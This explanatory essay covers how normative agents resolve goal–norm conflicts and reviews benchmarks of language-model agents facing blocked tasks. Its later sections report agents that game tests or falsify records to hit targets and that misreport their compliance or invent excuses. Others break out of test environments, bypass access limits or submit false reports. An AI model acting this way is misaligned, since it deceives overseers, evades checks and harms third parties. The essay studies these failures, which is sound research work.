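The same punishment deters the robot from making the routine delivery only if it has a blood sample to collect. In the last row, which is awkward for the hospital, an idle robot could stay off the wet floor without giving anything up, but it has no reason to because punishment would take nothing from it.

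The agent then updates its goals. If it enters the corridor with the emergency drug, it drops its blood sample goal, because in the model, punishment always follows. The hospital can send another robot for the sample.

The rule considers each norm separately, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a delivery with an importance of 4 breaks two norms, and their punishments hinder two different goals with an importance of 3 each. Each punishment alone matters less than the delivery, so the robot breaks both norms and loses two goals to achieve one. The agent also has to know which goals compliance would hinder. If the norm bans medicine from ward W, the agent can tell from the goal itself, but if it bans the robot from K, the agent has to search for another route.

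Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, also describes simpler strategies. A "social" agent obeys every norm and a "rebellious" agent obeys none. A "fearful" agent obeys any norm that carries a punishment, even if the punishment would not affect its goals. In one example, a robot lawnmower must keep away from lakes but can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake. A social lawnmower would hit the child, whereas an agent that compares its goals could break the norm.

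### Social and selfish agents

Agent types are also central to *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001). BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each produced by a separate component of the agent. Dastani and van der Torre explain in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (2002) that these components may produce conflicting results, and that the way an agent resolves the conflicts determines its type. A social agent puts its obligations before its desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite.

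In a simple version, the agent goes through its components in a fixed order and accepts each statement unless it contradicts what it has already accepted. Suppose the hospital robot has the following three attitudes:

- Belief: the medicine can reach W only if the robot enters K.
- Obligation: the robot does not enter K.
- Desire: the medicine reaches W.

A social robot accepts the belief and then the obligation. Together these imply that the medicine will not reach W, so the robot rejects the desire and stays out of the corridor. A selfish robot accepts the desire before it considers the obligation, so it rejects the obligation and delivers the medicine.

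The result can also depend on whether, when the ban arrived, the delivery was already an intention, meaning a goal the robot had committed to.

| Order | Delivery is only a desire | Delivery is already an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Stays out | Stays out |
| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Stays out | Enters K |
| Beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions | Enters K | Enters K if it still desires the delivery |

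The first two orders both put obligations before desires, but they lead to different decisions once the robot has formed an intention. Knowing that an agent is "social" is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

Beliefs come first in all three orders. If they came last, the robot would accept both the ban and the delivery, and then reject the belief that they conflict. This matters most for indirect incompatibility, because a ban on K contradicts the desire to have medicine in W only if the robot believes that every route goes through K. A ban on medicine in W contradicts that desire whatever the robot believes about the building.

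Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) write in *BOID\** that the original architecture was meant to produce goals for an ordinary planner to pursue. If a social robot lacks the belief about K, it will accept both the ban and the delivery, and the conflict will appear only when the planner finds no compliant plan. With a fixed order of components, the robot also treats an emergency drug like a routine prescription. To distinguish them, the designer has to rank individual desires and obligations.

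### Arguing over rewards and punishments

With a fixed order, the agent cannot question whether a norm should apply in the present case. Modgil and Luck (2008), in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, let agents argue about this. They build on a theory by Phan Minh Dung, in which a reasoner has a set of arguments and knows which ones attack which others. The reasoner looks for sets whose members do not attack one another and that defend their members against every outside attack. Such a set is called a preferred extension if no larger one contains it.

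Modgil and Luck use an extended version, in which an argument can also attack an attack. For example, two agents disagree about the weather in Hawaii. The BBC forecasts cool weather and CNN forecasts hot weather, so the two forecasts attack each other. One agent says the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels CNN's attack on the BBC forecast. The other replies that CNN is statistically more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This last argument settles the dispute in CNN's favour.

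When a norm conflicts with a desire, the arguments for them attack each other because the agent can pursue only one. Other agents can offer rewards or threaten punishments. A reward and the desire attack each other too, since the agent receives the reward only if it gives up the desire. A punishment attacks the desire, but the desire does not attack the punishment, so an agent that cares more about its desire can keep it and accept the punishment.

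In the main example, an agent is going to a conference in Hawaii and wants to stay on Waikiki beach, but a norm requires it to stay in a cheap hotel.

1. An agent representing the system argues that norms should come before desires. The traveller replies that its own desires should come first in this case, because the project has plenty of money left. The desire prevails.
2. An enforcement agent threatens to refuse funding for a meeting in Leipzig. The traveller says that it would rather stay on the beach, so it keeps its desire and accepts the punishment.
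3. Another agent offers the traveller a laptop, which it already intends to get. It agrees that the laptop is worth more than the beach and books the cheap hotel.

The agents also check the facts behind a goal before they argue about its importance. If the hospital closed K because the floor was wet, a robot could argue that the floor has since dried. If the hospital agrees, it no longer has a reason for the ban, and the robot can deliver the medicine without anyone comparing the delivery with a penalty.

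But the traveller gets a laptop only because it first refused to comply. An agent that expected such offers would have a reason to refuse even when willing to obey. Modgil and Luck also leave planning out of their model, so the agents need a rule stating that the norm and the desire conflict. In the hotel example, the rule says that an agent in a cheap hotel in Hawaii is not staying on Waikiki. In the corridor example, someone would have to supply a rule that delivering to W requires entering K.

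### Arguments for and against a plan

Shams and colleagues apply argumentation to complete plans. For each plan, the agent constructs one argument for the plan, one for every goal that at least one plan achieves, and one for every norm that the plan activates. It then adds attacks:

- A goal attacks the plan if the plan does not achieve it.
- A norm attacks the plan if the plan breaks it.
- Two goals, two norms, or a goal and a norm attack each other if they conflict.

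A preference can block an attack between goals and norms. If the agent strictly prefers the norm to the goal, the goal's attack on the norm fails, but the norm's attack on the goal still succeeds.

Next, the agent labels the arguments. An argument is "in" if every argument that successfully attacks it is "out", and "out" if at least one successful attacker is "in". Any other argument is "undecided". A valid labelling is preferred if no other valid labelling has all the same arguments "in" plus at least one more. A plan is justified if its argument is "in" under at least one preferred labelling.

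Suppose the hospital has closed the ramp for repairs, so the robot can reach the ward only by lift. Starting a shift triggers a ten-minute ban on riding the lift into the ward. The robot has two goals: D, to have the medicine in the ward at minute 5, and T, to return a trolley to a storeroom beside the pharmacy. The ban, N, conflicts with D but not with T. The robot considers three plans, all of which achieve T:

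| Plan | Achieves D? | Breaks N? | Arguments that attack the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliver on time, then return the trolley | Yes | Yes | N |
| B: return the trolley and make no delivery | No | No | D |
| C: return the trolley, then deliver at minute 8 | No | Yes | D and N |

D and N attack each other, and nothing attacks T. If the robot has no preference between D and N, there are two preferred labellings for each plan, one with D "in" and N "out" and the other with the reverse. Plan A is "in" when N is "out", and plan B is "in" when D is "out", so both are justified. Plan C, which breaks the ban and still fails to deliver the medicine on time, is not justified, because one of its two attackers is "in" under either labelling.

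Shams and colleagues choose between justified plans by first comparing the goals each plan achieves. If that does not decide the choice, they compare the norms each plan breaks. Plan A achieves D and T, while plan B achieves only T, so A is the best plan.

If the robot prefers obeying the ban to making the delivery, the attack from D on N fails, so N is always "in" and D is always "out". This makes plan A "out" and plan B "in", and the robot returns the trolley without delivering the medicine. If it instead prefers the delivery, only plan A is justified.

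### What the agent can explain

A plan is "in" exactly when every goal it fails to achieve and every norm it breaks is "out". An agent with a justified plan can therefore explain any failure or violation by pointing to a conflicting goal or norm. Shams, De Vos and colleagues use this property in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* to generate explanations as a series of questions and answers.

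In their example, an agent wants to go on strike and also to submit a report, which requires being at the office. If a person asks why its plan leaves out the report, the agent answers that the plan achieves the goal of going on strike, which conflicts with submitting the report. If the person asks why the agent missed an obligatory meeting, it answers that it complied with another norm, which required it to attend an interview.

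If the hospital robot follows plan B, a nurse can ask why the medicine did not arrive. The robot would answer that it obeyed the ban on using the lift, which conflicts with delivering the medicine. If it follows plan A, a safety officer can ask why it broke the ban, and it would answer that it did so to get the medicine to the ward by minute 5.

These answers are more useful than a score, because the nurse learns which norm to ask the hospital to change. But when the robot has no preference between the goal and the ban, it can defend both plans equally well, so its answers identify the conflict without explaining why the robot resolved it as it did. To understand that, the nurse would also need to know the robot's preferences, or that it chose the plan that achieved more goals. Shams and colleagues left it to future work to test the explanations on people.

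### When no plan is justified

The method depends on recognising every conflict between a goal and a norm, but the definition that Shams and colleagues use misses bans on earlier steps, such as entering K.

Suppose the hospital replaces the ban on the lift with a ban on entering K. D and N then do not attack each other, so both are always "in". N defeats plan A, D defeats plan B, and both defeat plan C, so none of the plans is justified, even though the robot has a clear choice between delivering the medicine and obeying the ban. Preferences do not change this result, because they only affect attacks between goals and norms, and here there are none.

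A designer could correct this by making a goal and a norm attack each other whenever planning shows that the agent cannot satisfy both. Shams and colleagues wanted to avoid the search over all plans that this requires, but the agent could still give a short explanation once the search had found the conflict.

Their earthquake example also shows why it matters to identify conflicts correctly. They count one of its four plans as justified even though it does not achieve the hospital goal, because they say this goal conflicts with the duty to stop contaminated water. But in this plan the duty begins at time 8 and the water stops at time 9, after the hospital has stopped needing it, so there is no conflict by their own definition. The hospital goal fails only because the agent fetches the medicine too late, from 13 to 16, so the plan should not count as justified. If the agent also fetched medicine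 from 2 to 5, it would achieve both goals without breaking any norm.

### How an institution can respond to disobedience

An agent's reasons for breaking a norm can also matter to whoever enforces it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguish four types:

| Type | What the agent wants | Institution's response |
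|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | To avoid being seen or punished | Sanction the agent and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | To have the sanction waived for a good reason | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | To get the norm changed, while accepting the sanction | Sanction the agent and consider changing the norm |
| Trolling | To attract attention and be punished | Sanction the agent and exclude the case from reviews of the norm |

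The same behaviour can belong to different types, depending on the agent's motive. A driverless taxi that speeds to arrive sooner commits a direct violation, but speeding because its passenger has a medical emergency may be a justified exception. An agent that breaks a norm because the benefit exceeds the expected fine also commits a direct violation.

The institution first determines whether the agent has broken a norm, then classifies the violation, then responds. It keeps the norms separate from its enforcement policy, so waiving a sanction doesn't change the norm or erase the violation. Suppose the hospital repeatedly excuses robots that take emergency drugs through K. It can use its records of how often this happens to decide whether the ban needs a permanent exception. The hospital can thus discover at run time a conflict that the designers missed.

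If the institution cannot validate an agent's justification, it treats the case as a direct violation by default. This discourages false excuses, but it can also penalise an agent that had a good reason but too little evidence. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution makes no mistakes and leave appeals to future work.

The agent makes its own decision by comparing its options in pairs. For options a and b, let J(a, b) be the weight of the reasons for choosing a rather than b, and R(a, b) the weight with which those reasons count against choosing b. Then

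- a is acceptable against b if J(a, b) ≥ R(b, a);
- a is required against b if R(a, b) > J(b, a).

In one example, activists want to post images promoting breast cancer checks on a social media platform that bans such images as explicit. An activist can obey, post secretly, or post openly as a protest. Comparing the weights for open protest and obedience gives 8 ≥ 3 and 5 > 4, so protest is both acceptable and required. Comparing open protest with secret posting gives 6 ≥ 4 and 4 > 3, with the same result, so the activist protests openly.

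Using two weights allows an option to be acceptable without being required. Suppose the hospital robot has these weights:

| Choice | J: reasons for it | R: reasons against the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the medicine | 5 | 2 |
| Stay out of K | 4 | 3 |

Delivery is acceptable because 5 ≥ 3, and staying out is acceptable because 4 ≥ 2. Neither is required, because 2 < 4 and 3 < 5. The robot then uses a third weight to rank the acceptable options. A single score would rank one option above the other without showing that both were acceptable. But the robot still adds numbers within each comparison. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the numbers in their example by hand and did not test the method empirically.

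### Where the preferences come from

Giving reasons makes a decision easier to question, but at some point the agent still has to treat one thing as more important than another. Modgil and Luck go furthest in letting agents argue about what matters more, but they assume that their traveller prefers the beach to the meeting without representing its reason. López y López and colleagues derive the importance of goals from the agent's motivations, but take those motivations as given.

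In Shams and colleagues' approach, an agent without enough preferences to compare two sets of goals chooses the plan that achieves more goals. Suppose a robot has one justified plan to deliver an emergency drug and another to return two trolleys. Without a ranking between them, it would return the trolleys. Designers can prevent this by ranking the drug above the trolleys, but they have to think of the comparison in advance.

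Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, propose that agents reason about the social and moral values that norms are meant to serve. The hospital might ban robots from a wet corridor to prevent accidents and from a sterile room to prevent infections. A robot carrying an emergency drug could justify entering the corridor if it can do so safely, but refuse to enter the sterile room because doing so might endanger other patients. It could apply the same reasoning to a new norm that nobody had ranked against its goals. But someone still has to rank the values, and a robot's owner may put prompt delivery above infection control when the hospital would do the opposite.

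## Language-model agents given a task that a rule blocks

The agents described so far store goals and norms as separate items, and a planner, a guard or a formula compares them. A language-model agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. It receives both goals and rules as text in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, or documents it opens while working. The model generates each action from all of this text. Usually no separate component checks whether any plan can achieve the goal without breaking a rule, and no code specifies what the agent does if none can.

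Suppose the hospital robot ran on such a model. A nurse asks it to take medicine to ward W, but a manual on the hospital's network bans robots from corridor K. The model might read the manual, work out that both routes go through K and tell the nurse that it cannot deliver. It might instead miss the conflict, or notice it and drive through K anyway. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often models break a rule that prevents them from completing a task.

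### Programs that cannot pass their tests honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests that check the finished program. In one version they changed one expected answer so that, for example, a function had to return 3 where the specification called for 2. In the other they kept the correct test and added one that required a different answer for the same input. They instructed the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. For the tasks from real software projects, they confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

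If the goal is to pass the tests as written, the conflict is direct, because every program that passes them violates the specification. Another rule forbids the agent from avoiding the conflict by editing the tests.

On 349 tasks from software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of those whose tests expected one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on 103 short programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong answer. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that recognised a test and gave the answer it expected. On the software projects, the models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty does not explain the cheating. All these models date from 2025 or earlier,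 so the rates are weak evidence of how often their successors cheat.

### Targets that honest work cannot meet

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has ethical, legal or safety rules to follow and a performance target to meet. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database are eligible, because the other 25 have a lab result just above the limit. The model Minimax-M2.7 described those 25 results as probable data-entry errors, without any evidence, and replaced them with lower ones.

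Taken literally, no plan can achieve this goal even without norms, because it requires inviting 50 eligible patients and there are only 30. The model instead pursued a report that met the quota, which was possible but against the rules. If we treat that report as the goal, the incompatibility is indirect. A truthful report of 50 invitations would break no rule, but with this database the agent can report 50 only by falsifying records or inviting the wrong people.

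The latest version of the paper covers 12 models available in the spring of 2026. A run counted as a violation if a panel of language models judged that the agent had intentionally broken a rule.

| Model | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% |

The zero failure rate comes from 80 runs, and Li and colleagues calculate that it is statistically compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of scenarios. No human checked the panel's scores, though at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs.

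Newer models were not reliably better. The rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, but only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. Both were increases, from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

Each scenario came in two wordings. The stricter one told the agent to make sure it met the target, and the softer one only mentioned that a good result depended on it. With the softer wording, an agent could carry out its instructions and report that it had missed the target, so the rules blocked the target but not the task. Models still broke the rules with this wording, and GPT-5.5 did so in 25.0% of runs, compared with 17.5% with the stricter wording. The setting also affected how often models misbehaved. Models checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold manipulated the data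 in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but misbehaved in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

### Rules in workplace documents

In these first two experiments, the model received the rule in its instructions. At work, rules are often in a procedure manual that somebody has to open. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, a user hands over an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can do most of it, but finishing requires changing something that a rule protects, such as a payment that needs two signatures and has only one. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent can comply only by stopping and reporting what is missing.

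Lee and colleagues ran each scenario with the rule in an internal document that the task referred to, and again with the same rule in the user's request. They also varied what they call persistence. In the persistent runs, the agent had instructions not to stop until it had finished, and if it stopped early, the software sent it back to work up to six times. The table gives violation rates averaged over 12 open models in November 2026.

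| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The control runs had no rule and included a circumstance that permitted the action. The models took the action in 64% to 94% of these runs, so most of the restraint in the other runs came from the rule, not from general caution or incompetence. Models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. With the rule in a document and persistence on, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

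The scenarios include both direct and indirect conflicts. A payment with a missing signature is an indirect conflict, because nothing forbids the payment once the second person has signed. A task to delete a set of mailboxes is a direct conflict while any of them are under a legal hold. Lee and colleagues group their results by subject, such as data leakage or service disruption, so the figures do not show whether models break rules more often in direct or indirect conflicts.

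They interpret the gap between the two rows of the table as a preference for rules that arrive through the user's instructions. This is plausible, but some of the gap may come from an extra step the agent has to take when the rule is in a document. The user's request states both the rule and the items it covers, whereas an agent that finds the rule in a document has to combine it with what a work tool shows about each item before it can see that the task is blocked.

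### Requests that a policy forbids

In customer-service tests, the customer's goal often conflicts directly with the company's policy. For example, a customer wants to cancel a booking, but the policy does not allow it. Under the scoring rules in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent is correct to refuse, and it breaks the policy if it gives in to an emotional appeal or a threat to complain. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 such policy cases, with simulated customers who differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal. The agent's decision is scored as correct if it leads to the outcome that the policy prescribes.

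However, the rule in such a test blocks the customer's goal, not the agent's assignment. The company has asked the agent to serve customers within the policy, so the agent does its job when it refuses a request that the policy forbids. An agent assigned to send a payment, by contrast, hasn't finished its task if it leaves the payment unsent. A high score on the test therefore doesn't show that an agent would stop when a rule blocks its own assignment.

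Test designers also have to make sure that no compliant plan exists. The airline test described earlier did not meet this condition, because its policy let customers upgrade first.

### Stopping, and saying why

Some benchmarks specify what a good refusal contains. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent given an instruction whose requirements cannot all be met must identify the contradiction, explain it and ask for clarification. An agent that silently drops one requirement fails, even if it drops the less important one. The explanation gives the user the information needed to change the goal or ask someone to lift the rule.

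A model can also avoid the forbidden action without giving the real reason. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes agents for which no single reply could satisfy all their instructions, for example because they had to be helpful and truthful while keeping something from the user. Under moderate pressure, GPT-4o invented audit restrictions and error codes that were not in its instructions. If the hospital robot blamed a broken lift for a delivery that a norm had blocked, the nurse would call a technician instead of asking the hospital to open the corridor.

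Agents that break the rule may also misreport doing so. Lee and colleagues had another language model examine 178 violations from persistent runs. In 60 of them, the agent falsely stated in its final report that it had complied, and in 67 it disclosed the violation, with or without a justification. In most of the others, it described the action without calling it a violation.

### Noticing the conflict and proceeding

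A model may break a rule because it never connected the rule with its task, or because it made the connection and went ahead anyway. Clearer documents could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Lee and colleagues found that in 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules in persistent runs, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. These agents had opened the right document, but that alone doesn't show that they realised the task was blocked. Better evidence comes from the examined sample of 178 violations. In 75% of these, the agent weighed the conflict in writing, and in 83% it gave the user's goal as a reason for overriding the rule. In 37, however, it took the forbidden action as a test or by mistake. The sample includes only tasks on which the same model had stopped when it was not under pressure to finish, so the proportions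 may differ for other violations.

In one run, a model called Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant, but the payment lacked the required second signature. The model stopped and reported this. After the software had sent it back to work twice, the model wrote that the emergency payment option was meant for payments the bank had returned, then used that option anyway. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the model did not pay even after the software had sent it back to work six times.

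Li and colleagues tested whether models recognised their violations by asking each one to judge its own runs afterwards. The models rated 247 of their 298 violations, or 83%, as unethical. They could therefore usually recognise a violation once they had no task left to complete, but they may not have recognised it while working.

The clinical-trial run falls somewhere between ignorance and open defiance. The model noted that 25 patients were above the limit, then gave a reason to treat their results as errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated. When the models saw evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that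 preserved this belief. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, though it had not finished investigating how much the models had worked out.

### What changes the rate

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions and the agents' options but kept the contradictory tests the same. The figures are the share of impossible tasks each model passed.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
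| Strict instead of loose instructions | Short problems | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% | – |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Software projects | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and flag a human | Software projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | Much smaller effect |

The loosest instructions told the models to pass all the tests. A second version dropped this blocked goal and asked only for a program that followed the specification, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems. The strictest version told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and they cheated much less. The same kind of instruction made much less difference on software projects.

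The option to stop was more effective there, at least for the OpenAI models. An agent that reported a faulty task ended its run immediately, whereas in the standard version it kept receiving feedback about failed tests and could try again. Allowing several submissions by itself raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%. The option to stop also made the models slightly less successful on ordinary tasks.

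Making an agent persist has the opposite effect, because it takes away the chance to stop. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause half of the added violations, which occurred before the software had sent the agent back to work. A message that gave the agent another turn without telling it to continue made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. OpenAI observed something similar during a 2026 evaluation that led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's report, agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly used forbidden methods when they could not solve them.

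Wording can also determine whether an instruction gives the agent a rule at all. Anthropic advises the organisations that test its models to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment. If the agent discovers that the claim is false, it learns that its instructions contain an error, but it still has no rule against going online.

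Anthropic also asks testers to confirm in advance that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one is blocked. This check resembles the basic test that designers can run on a planner, but to serve the same purpose it has to apply every rule of the exercise. Otherwise, testers could approve a task that an agent can solve only by leaving the permitted area, which is the kind of task that causes trouble.

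Checks outside the model do not depend on its choices. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, but they could still write programs tailored to the tests. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. Language models that read the transcripts afterwards caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In some of the cases they missed, the cheating model had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

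A check can also block an action before it happens, like the guards described earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied such a check to customer-service agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The check improved compliance without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. Some of the blocked actions lacked only the customer's consent or proof of identity, which the agent could still obtain, so these tasks had compliant plans and the check pushed the agent towards one. Where no compliant plan exists, blocking prevents the violation but leaves the task unfinished, and someone needs to be told. The classifier that Anthropic introduced for its own tests in 2026 blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

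### What models learn from impossible tasks

A programmer decides whether a BDI agent with a blocked goal obeys the rule or compares penalties. A language model's behaviour in this situation comes largely from training, where developers reward it for completing tasks. If a training task is impossible without cheating, only runs that cheat can earn the full reward. Anthropic reported that such tasks, and those that merely allow cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In the spring of 2026, it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

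To test whether rewarding cheating makes a model more willing to break rules, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can have this effect. It is weaker evidence about blocked goals in particular, because the model could cheat in these environments whether or not it could also have solved them honestly.

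### From tests to real systems

Violation rates in a benchmark don't measure how often agents break rules in real use, and for some models they may overstate it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. Hsu and Arnesen did not study the benchmarks discussed here.

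Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The report describes selected examples, so it gives no rate for this behavior.

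The case of the data behind a fee is an indirect conflict if Claude had no other source for the data. The goal itself was allowed, because anyone who pays may have the data. An agent without the means to pay could have asked for a way to do so.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It could have chosen a harmless example, so no rule blocked its goal. A search for compliant plans would have found one, but the tip would still have been sent unless something stopped the model from submitting the form.
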